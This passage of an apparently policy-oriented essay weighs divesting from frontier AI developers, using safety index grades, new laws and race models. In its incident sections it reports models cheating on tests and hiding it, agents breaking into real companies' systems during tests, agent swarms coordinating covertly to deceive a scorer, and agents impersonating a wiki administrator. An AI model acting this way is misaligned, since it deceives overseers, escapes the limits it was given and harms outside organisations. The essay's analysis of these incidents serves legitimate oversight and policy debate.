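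The order also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. OpenAI's results have varied too. In September, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models had. The institute, a British government body, ran the test before the model's release, with the model's safeguards against hacking switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's test, came out less than two months later. The two results would have given an investor opposite impressions of OpenAI, though they don't conflict, since the models and the tasks differ.

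*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) raises the concern that cheating on minor tasks may predict something worse. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. No developer can claim to have solved the problem. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that all five models in a British test of hacking tasks had cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

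### Grades for the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies rather than models. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, published this fourth edition in July. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, from company documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in six areas, using fixed standards. The overall score is the average of the six areas, on a scale where a C is worth 2.0 and a B 3.0.

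| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | C- | D- | F |
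| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

"Safety frameworks" covers a company's published rules for spotting and handling dangerous abilities in its models. "Existential safety" covers its preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The experts described differences between companies that plausibly affect risk. They credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to outside audits, and OpenAI with strong external testing. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure there for an alarming test result to affect a decision to release a model. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had published no framework.

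An investor could exclude companies that score below a minimum grade, but the result would depend heavily on the grade chosen. Requiring a C keeps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Requiring a C+ keeps only Anthropic, because OpenAI missed that grade by 0.02 points. Requiring a B- excludes all nine companies, because Anthropic missed it by 0.04. A slightly better grade in one of the six areas would have been enough for either company to reach the grade it missed. The institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the experts agreed.

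The graders also have their own views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of them are prominent in warning about advanced AI. One indicator they use is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. An investor who doesn't share that aim may not want the indicator to count.

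Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download and modify their models. The objection is fair for one indicator, which measures whether a company stops customers from retraining a model to remove its safeguards. A company can hardly do that once customers have downloaded the model. But Mistral could still publish a safety framework, and the case for testing before release is stronger when a company can't recall the model afterwards.

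### What the law will reveal

New laws will give investors more evidence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

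Audits may start sooner than that. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised the White House that they would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the auditors may have few standards to apply at first. The promise is voluntary, but an investor can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor and can ask to see the findings.

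These rules make a worst-offender list more practical than it was for Sudan divestment, when companies had to disclose much less. But once every large developer has to publish a framework, having one no longer sets a company apart, so investors have to judge what the framework commits it to do.

### Pressure to catch up

The institute publishes its grades partly to pressure companies through their reputations. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at AI companies, and that most of them now answer it, after showing little or no interest at first. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, also counted five of eight companies taking part, so participation has not grown since December. In July xAI failed to respond for the first time since the first edition.

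The latest grades give no sign that a bad grade leads a company to improve. Of the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions, one improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. Some of that may come from changes to the index, which added a new expert and two indicators on incidents and military work. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which suggests that laws had more influence than grades.

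Investors might do better than graders because they can attach money to their demands, especially when a company is selling new shares. As with Birch's treatment plant, their chances are best when the step they ask for is cheap. Publishing a framework costs a frontier developer almost nothing. Outside testing costs more. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that soaring computing costs are squeezing the testers, but a developer could easily cover them. A company that delays a new model for six months while rivals release theirs could lose its place in the market, and it is hard to imagine any shareholder offering enough to make up for that.

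### A draft rule

A rule for AI modelled on the Sudan laws might work like this:

1. The investor lists a frontier developer that has no published framework stating which test results would stop a release, that releases its most capable model without first giving an independent tester access, or that misses the legal deadline for reporting a serious incident.
2. The investor sends the company its evidence and allows 90 days for a reply. During that time it buys no new shares or bonds from the company.
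3. The company stays off the list if it corrects the failure, by publishing the framework, admitting the tester or giving a full account of the incident. An independent third party has to confirm this.
4. If the company does nothing, the investor sells. It can buy again after the company has released another major model under the improved practice. A company that later drops the practice goes back on the list without a second warning.
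5. The rule expires when the law requires outside audits of every frontier developer and lets a regulator stop a release. Until then, the investor reviews the criteria every year.

The 90-day notice period comes from the Sudan laws, but 90 days is a long time in AI. Gray Swan was testing GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the AI Security Institute published its results for GPT-6 Astra, so a company could release a new model and replace it before the notice ran out. The draft therefore stops new purchases immediately. It also includes a yearly review, because a test that separates good companies from bad ones in 2026 may be useless by 2028.

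The choice of criteria matters more than the procedure. The table applies some possible grounds for listing to the evidence from 2026:

| Ground for listing | Companies that fail | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| No published safety framework | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | Yes |
| Framework does not tie test results to release decisions | xAI | Mostly, from the text |
| A model cheated in more than half of Gray Swan's runs | Google, xAI | Yes |
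| Weakened an earlier pledge to pause | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI | Yes, by comparing versions |
| Kept a serious incident quiet | OpenAI, apparently | Only after someone reveals it |
| Protects its models poorly against theft | Unknown | No |

An investor who used every ground would divest from all nine companies. The draft rule uses only some of those grounds, and would probably list xAI and the four companies without a framework. It would keep the four that the index ranks highest.

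Those four include the companies with the most powerful models. DeepSeek was not among the ten most capable developers when the institute chose companies for the index. Anthropic, at the top of the index, had built a system called Mythos that found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software, in some cases for less than $50 a run. A careful company with a very dangerous model may pose more risk than a careless one with a weaker model, just as Elm makes far more pesticide than Birch without dumping any waste. An investor could demand more of a company as its models become more capable. A framework might be enough for a developer well behind the frontier, while a developer at the frontier would also need outside audits and someone outside senior management who can stop a release.

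### Promises that companies take back

A published policy is only useful to an investor if the company keeps it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged to stop development unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. By July 2026 all four had weakened or dropped those pledges, and some would now pause only depending on what competitors did. The institute's experts thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. They advised Anthropic, despite its top grade, to reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments.

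Supporters of a list can reply that the changes were public, so anyone can compare the old policy with the new one. Under the draft rule, a company also goes back on the list as soon as it drops the practice that got it removed. But by then investors may have held the shares for years because of a promise that the company abandoned when keeping it began to matter.

A rule against weakened pledges is also unfair to companies that once made them, because a company that never promised to pause can't break that promise. It would be fairer to ask every company whether its current policy commits it to stop at a stated point, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they would support a pause, but only if well-funded rivals in several countries stopped at the same time, and none has offered to stop first. An investor who considers a commitment to stop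 regardless of rivals essential would have to sell even the best-rated developers, so this conduct test would lead to something close to whole-industry exclusion.

### Serious incidents at well-rated companies

The companies with the best grades also had some of the most alarming accidents of 2026. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the models a hacking challenge in pre-release testing. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

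Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case in September. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection live. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

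Other developers had similar trouble. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) that Meta had confirmed a break-in by one of its models. The Indian Express reported three break-ins by Google's Gemini in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked real people and organisations during separate British government tests.

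These events weaken the claim that a good grade means a safe company. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before any company had disclosed its break-ins, so Anthropic's B- for current harms and OpenAI's C+ for risk assessment do not reflect them. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

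Counting incidents would produce a worse ranking, however, because the count depends on how hard a company looks and how much it admits. A company that never searched would report no incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a case. Its staff came across the missing records in August while preparing files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

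OpenAI seems to have kept another incident to itself. Its agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board, and in May began impersonating one of the wiki's administrators. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI apparently knew about this for many months before it became public.

An investor should judge a company by how serious an incident was, how quickly it told the people affected, and whether it let outsiders investigate. Anthropic did fairly well on the last point. Its agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. But the agreement initially lasts only eight weeks, and Anthropic must consent to any extension. Investors should ask the same questions about OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the answers may well change how the companies rank.

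### Rewarding paperwork

Bams and van der Kroft found that responsible investors have tended to reward companies for policies and targets more than for results, and AI ratings could lead them to repeat the mistake. Ten of the index's 37 indicators concern information sharing, including whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Six of the nine companies got their best or equal-best grade in that area. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth.

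Leaving out those ten indicators and averaging the letter grades in the other five areas gives the same order, with Anthropic at about 2.4, OpenAI 2.0, Google DeepMind 1.8 and Meta 1.0. Lower in the ranking, companies with better paperwork don't always have better results. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no frameworks, but both did better than Meta on current harms, the area closest to measuring results. An investor who looked only at current harms would sell Meta before either of them.

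Outside tests such as Gray Swan's are a better answer because a company can't pass them by writing a policy, but it matters who pays the testers. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to developers. It is preparing 12 more tests with Nvidia, whose model did very badly on prompt injection.

Non-profit testers also have ties to the industry. Transluce, for example, received 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These were unrestricted donations, and Transluce accepts no money that would give a donor control over its findings. It follows a standard set by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes the group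 as closely tied to the industry through donors and former staff. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the standard for overlooking evaluators' recent jobs at AI companies and pending job offers. The standard also does not address evaluators' fear of losing access to the next model if they publish a harsh report. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will amount to meaningful oversight.

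None of this shows that an evaluator has slanted a result. But an investor who relies on these tests should give more weight to government testers, and to evaluators who disclose their funding sources and can't lose access over an unfavorable report. The institute's latest survey helps a little by asking companies about their financial ties to the evaluators they use.

### Money for the best-rated developer

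A good grade may also bring money to a company that is building something dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest-rated developers, will probably spend much of the money from their planned share sales on training stronger models. The experts who gave Anthropic its C+ also gave it a D+ for existential safety and judged the industry's efforts in that area "entirely inadequate".

The draft rule limits this problem because it covers what investors should sell without requiring them to buy anything. An investor could limit it further by holding the better companies' existing shares, with their voting rights, but refusing to buy newly issued ones. That would give up the strongest reward investors can offer, since fast-growing companies want new money most. People who think even the safest developer speeds up the race will consider any reward a mistake.

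### The boycott of ChatGPT

Consumers have already tried singling out one AI company. *Is any AI safe from your boycott?*, an April 2026 article in Imperial College London's student newspaper, Felix, describes QuitGPT, a campaign asking people to stop using OpenAI's chatbot. The campaign grew after reports that the American immigration agency ICE was using the chatbot in its deportation campaign, and that OpenAI's president had given $25 million to President Trump's main fundraising group. It gained strength in March, when OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its technology in classified operations. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms because of concerns about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

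Customers can hurt a company more directly than shareholders can, because the company loses revenue when a user cancels a subscription. After OpenAI's Pentagon deal, Anthropic's Claude rose to first place in Apple's App Store. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly added safeguards to the agreement and admitted that the company had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". It is hard to say how much the boycott contributed, because critics of many kinds were attacking the deal. The campaign estimates that 4 million people have "taken action", which could mean anything from cancelling a subscription to sharing a post.

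The boycott also shows a problem with targeting a single company. Its complaints were about politics, deportation and war, and had little to do with how carefully OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI was also not the only AI company working with the military. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Anthropic have all sought defence partnerships. The institute's experts criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the company's system, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

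Someone who objects to unrestricted military use has some reason to prefer Anthropic to OpenAI, but someone who objects to military AI in general has to leave both. In a poll of Felix's Instagram followers, about two-thirds of those who had switched because of the Pentagon deal chose Claude, and another 19 per cent chose Google's Gemini, so most had moved from one frontier developer to another. In the same month, Anthropic began supplying Mythos to a small group of large technology companies.

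## The case for divesting from every frontier AI developer

Switching from ChatGPT to Claude doesn't satisfy someone who objects to the frontier race itself. An investor with that objection would refuse to hold either company, or any of their rivals, whatever grades they get for safety. The argument runs as follows:

1. Frontier development exposes people to a risk of catastrophe that they have not agreed to bear.
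2. Each developer's progress pushes the others to hurry.
3. So even a careful developer raises the total risk.
4. Anyone who finances a frontier developer contributes to that risk.

### Who defends each step

An AI catastrophe would harm everyone, not just developers. A developer that speeds up gets the benefit of arriving sooner but bears only part of the danger it adds, which Gan (2026) calls a hazard externality in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Kemp and colleagues think it is immoral to fund or profit from endangering future generations, who can't consent to the danger.

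The complaint about consent makes more sense as a complaint about missing rules. Nobody asks each person under a flight path for permission, and most people accept this because governments regulate aircraft. The new American laws on AI make developers publish and report information but don't limit how fast they develop it. Racing may also make public agreement harder to reach. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which hinders debate about the risks.

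Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic can raise the industry's standards more easily if it leads, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for this. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and brought larger immediate rewards, but it built up a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. The results suggest that people chose it partly because they feared falling behind and partly in response to their opponents. Players bore the risks they took, whereas frontier developers impose most of theirs on other people and so may have even less reason to hold back.

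*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) applies the argument to careful developers. It says that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set an example on safety, which leads other companies both to race and to copy the example. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. Someone who thought better of those standards could accept the same description and reach the opposite conclusion, so the third step doesn't follow from the second without a further judgment about whether the careful company's good example outweighs the racing it causes.

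The step about finance comes from Kemp and colleagues, who want investors to take a "Financial Hippocratic Oath" not to contribute to global risk through their investments. They recommend engaging with AI developers rather than excluding all of them, because the same AI system can do good or harm. Investors would draw up one watchlist of companies that might develop dangerous technology and another of customers likely to misuse it. They would then negotiate guidelines with the companies, such as publishing ethical rules and holding special board sessions on misuse. Companies that refused would face growing pressure. Kemp and colleagues therefore supply a premise for excluding the whole industry but prefer a targeted rule, and in 2024 they expected the difference between responsible and irresponsible developers to become clearer.

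Their own tests may now support divesting from some companies. They think engagement suits a company that investors can change within about five to ten years, depending on how urgent the threat is, and they see little hope of changing one whose business model is built on a global risk. Google could stop training frontier models and still sell advertising, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides their models. Five years is also a long time in a field where developers replace their best models within months.

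### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple model of how a race can produce a danger that none of the racers wants. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
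- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose three teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, μ and e both equal 1, and every team starts with a safety level of 0.5. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5 more than losing, so the team gains 0.005. But it already had a one-in-three chance of winning, and in those cases the cut raises the risk of disaster by 0.01, for an expected loss of 0.0033. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team benefits from cutting safety.

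The other two teams reason in the same way, and all three keep cutting until the gain equals the cost. This happens at a safety level of one-third, where the chance of disaster is 67 per cent. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.11. If all three had kept to complete safety, it would have been 0.33. In general, teams that know nothing settle at

s = μ / (en), or complete safety if μ is at least en

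where n is the number of teams. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer, because a team that doesn't much mind losing has little reason to take risks. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every case shown, although Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability.

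Surprisingly, knowing each team's capability makes the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, so a close race is very dangerous. Frontier developers are closer to this case than to the one where capabilities are unknown, since they release their models and publish the test scores.

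### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that teams differ in capability but are equally selfish, so none of them is careful out of conscience, which is the kind of care that matters to investors. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although a company might win customers with an AI that doesn't delete their files. It includes nobody outside the teams, so it has no regulator to impose a rule and no bystanders whose losses count.

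The model also doesn't include time. If every team lost the same amount of capability, the gaps between them would stay the same and so would the risk. The model therefore can't be used to assess the main benefit people hope for from slowing the whole industry, which is more time for safety research.

In Gan's model, developers divide their computing power between serving customers, capabilities research and safety research, and knowledge about safety builds up month by month. In the main scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interests. The chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent with racing and about 4 per cent with the rule.

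The 75 per cent figure is an assumption, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tried 25 per cent. In both versions of the model, competition for commercial leadership accounts for much of the extra danger, though how much depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes. Gan also assumes that a month of delay produces useful knowledge about safety. If it produced none, slowing down could prolong the exposure to dangerous systems without making them safer.

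Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also found that as more companies enter their model, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Companies may even keep racing when they expect AI to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

Not everyone who has modelled the race agrees. Ord argues in *AI races*, an unpublished paper, that companies are unlikely to end up with very low safety because all of them would prefer an alternative, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out, or an enforceable agreement to publish safety research. This shows that companies have a reason to make a deal, but not that they can make one while competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

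### What developers say about the race

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI endorsed the statement, saying that AI development may at some point speed up so much that the world will need to pace it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

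The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had become public a week earlier. Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

By September, Amodei (2026) wanted to slow AI development immediately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two spent making models safer could greatly reduce the risk.

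In November Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of frontier development generally. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic also voluntarily put off training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

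Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day, 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could rise as safeguards improve, but they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

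### Do the calls make developers more or less to blame?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have publicly described the dangers of AI, whereas tobacco companies spent decades denying that cigarettes were dangerous. Neither the two AI companies nor investors who follow the news can claim they were unaware of the risks.

In Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, not sharing the wrongdoer's purpose counts in a person's favour. A company that would gladly slow down if its rivals did is therefore less blameworthy than one that wants a reckless race. The developers are also under some pressure, because a company that stops alone may lose its place while barely slowing the race. But the threat of losing market share is much weaker than a threat at gunpoint, and nobody is forcing these companies to stay in the business.

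Calls for regulation are not proof of good motives either. Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies may support common rules simply because the rules relieve the pressure on them. That self-interest makes it more believable that the companies want the rules, but makes their support less admirable. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting Anthropic help set the pace while it is ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. A rule that slowed every developer equally would preserve Anthropic's lead.

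A company's sacrifices are better evidence than its requests. Anthropic accepted a six-week delay without waiting for anyone else, which is a real sacrifice when rivals release new models every few months. But the delay is far shorter than the 51 extra months in Gan's scenario, and Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment before training, not to slow the industry. The statements therefore support the charge against the race more than they excuse the companies in it. An investor might reasonably think less badly of Anthropic for the delay and still refuse to finance its next model.

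### The safer leader

Amodei's main defence of Anthropic is that a careful company at the front makes the whole industry safer through what he calls a "race to the top". He says that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, people choose to work there because of it and give that reason to the companies they turn down. Those companies, he says, almost always become more interested in the practice. This is first-hand evidence, but it comes from the head of the company whose strategy it supports, and he gives no figures. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates praise a practice only because they want the job.

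The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports the case in a different way. Suppose three teams know one another's capabilities, which are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and enmity is 1. The leader is 0.4 ahead, so it can maintain a safety level of 0.4. The table shows what happens if investors drive one team out or weaken all three.

| What investors achieve | Lead of the top team | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
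| Nothing | 0.4 | 60% |
| The top team leaves | 0.1 | 90% |
| The second team leaves | 0.5 | 50% |
| The third team leaves | 0.4 | 60% |
| Every team loses 0.2 of its capability | 0.4 | 60% |

The top team here cares no more about safety than the others, and its departure still raises the risk by half. If it cared more, losing it would be worse. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants exclusion to reduce harm, because a boycott that drives out the wrong company could increase the risk.

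But the calculation treats the teams' capabilities as fixed. Rivals copy a leader's methods, and its success brings more money into the field. A lead also helps only if the leader uses it to be cautious. The best-rated developers weakened their pledges to pause, which suggests that they use their leads to stay ahead.

Mowshowitz adds that a company could set a good example from second place without pushing the frontier forward. Amodei agrees that this would work to some extent, though less powerfully. In the model, however, a leader that dropped back to the level of its nearest rival would create the most dangerous race. Whether a careful company should lead depends on how much its lead speeds up the others, which nobody has measured.

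### Handing the lead to someone worse

If ethical investors withhold money from the companies that care about their views, less careful companies may get ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that those prepared to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, including several programmes run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Amodei worries that authoritarian states could build powerful AI before democracies do.

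Excluding every developer would hurt some more than others. Google and Meta can pay for AI from their advertising profits, and a state can pay for it from taxes. Exclusion would most hurt OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best safety grades, because they depend much more on outside money.

This reply works only if exclusion takes money from developers. If other investors buy whatever the ethical ones refuse, exclusion neither changes which developer leads nor slows any of them down. According to Gan's figures, a developer that lost 2 per cent of its research computing power would finish about three days later, and one that lost half would finish about four months later, so modest divestment is unlikely to change who wins.

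The argument about authoritarian states has critics. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) denies that racing, like defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. It argues that racing increases the risk of catastrophe and makes the other side more likely to race, and that people may overestimate what the winner gains. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to slow China down.

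These are good reasons to doubt that democracies must race. They don't show that an investor should weaken the most careful companies while the race continues. An investor who sells to avoid complicity can accept weakening them, but one who wants to reduce harm needs a reason to think exclusion will also slow the careless companies.

### What slowing down would cost

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is even partly right, delaying AI would kill people, and an investor who helps cause the delay shares some responsibility for those deaths.

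About 60 million people die each year. As a rough calculation, suppose advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, and a common rule delays it by the 51 months in Gan's scenario. Nearly 130 million people would then die because of the delay, or about 1.6 per cent of the people now alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still be justified if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than 1.6 percentage points. The cut in Gan's main scenario is far larger, though a catastrophe there need not kill everyone. An investor who puts the whole risk at 1 per cent should reject the delay on this basis, but one who also counts future generations would accept it for a much smaller cut.

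The argument can therefore still hold despite these benefits, but only if the risk is large enough, and nobody knows how large it is. The benefits also weaken the comparison with tobacco, because smokers lose almost nothing if cigarettes reach the shops four years later. If new models were limited, people could still use the existing ones, and some of the medical progress would come from those.

### A harm that depends on conduct

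Unlike cigarettes, which harm people whoever makes them, a frontier model might harm nobody. Amodei thinks the risk from building AI depends heavily on how a company trains its models, how well it can see what they are doing and whether it will hold them back. He rejects the idea that it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, the tobacco argument fails and investors should judge each developer by its conduct.

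Uncertainty about the harm doesn't by itself excuse developers. Kemp and colleagues think investors should act on any plausible global risk without waiting for it to pass a set probability. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the people on the pavement. But people accept some risk from sober drivers, so the comparison supports divesting from every developer only if all of them are taking unacceptable risks, as drunk drivers do.

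People who object to the AI race argue that competition stops even a good company from being careful enough. The current evidence partly supports them, since developers took precautions in 2026 and still had serious accidents. Altman and Brockman go further, warning that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. In that case, careful training isn't enough, and the harm starts to seem inherent in the product.

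Their warning concerns superintelligence, though, not the models that companies sell today. It gives investors more reason to object to what every frontier developer is trying to build than to treat a company's present business as if it were tobacco.

### Excluding every developer until limits exist

An investor who objects to the AI race but not to AI itself could exclude every frontier developer until binding limits are in place. This fits the objection better than permanent exclusion, because the limits would end the race while letting the industry continue. Like the Sudan laws, the exclusion would expire at a stated point. The investor also wouldn't have to rank companies by safety.

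The investor has to say in advance what would count. A reasonable test is that the limits apply to every frontier developer, restrict the pace or the capability of new models, let outsiders check compliance and carry serious penalties. None of the measures announced by November 2026 passes it:

| Measure | Who it covers | What it limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September | The six companies that signed | Neither pace nor capability | Voluntary, with no penalties |
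| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Pace, slightly | Voluntary |
| Amodei's five principles | American developers, if they become law | Pace | Proposal |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Every developer that agrees | Capability | Proposal |

Safety rules that don't limit the pace of development would probably not be enough. Gan concludes that the Accord won't slow the race, because developers would still gain as much from speeding up under its audits. In Gan's main scenario, making every developer spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 per cent. Investors would also have to decide whether an American law is enough while Chinese developers aren't bound by it. Demanding a worldwide treaty could make a temporary rule permanent.

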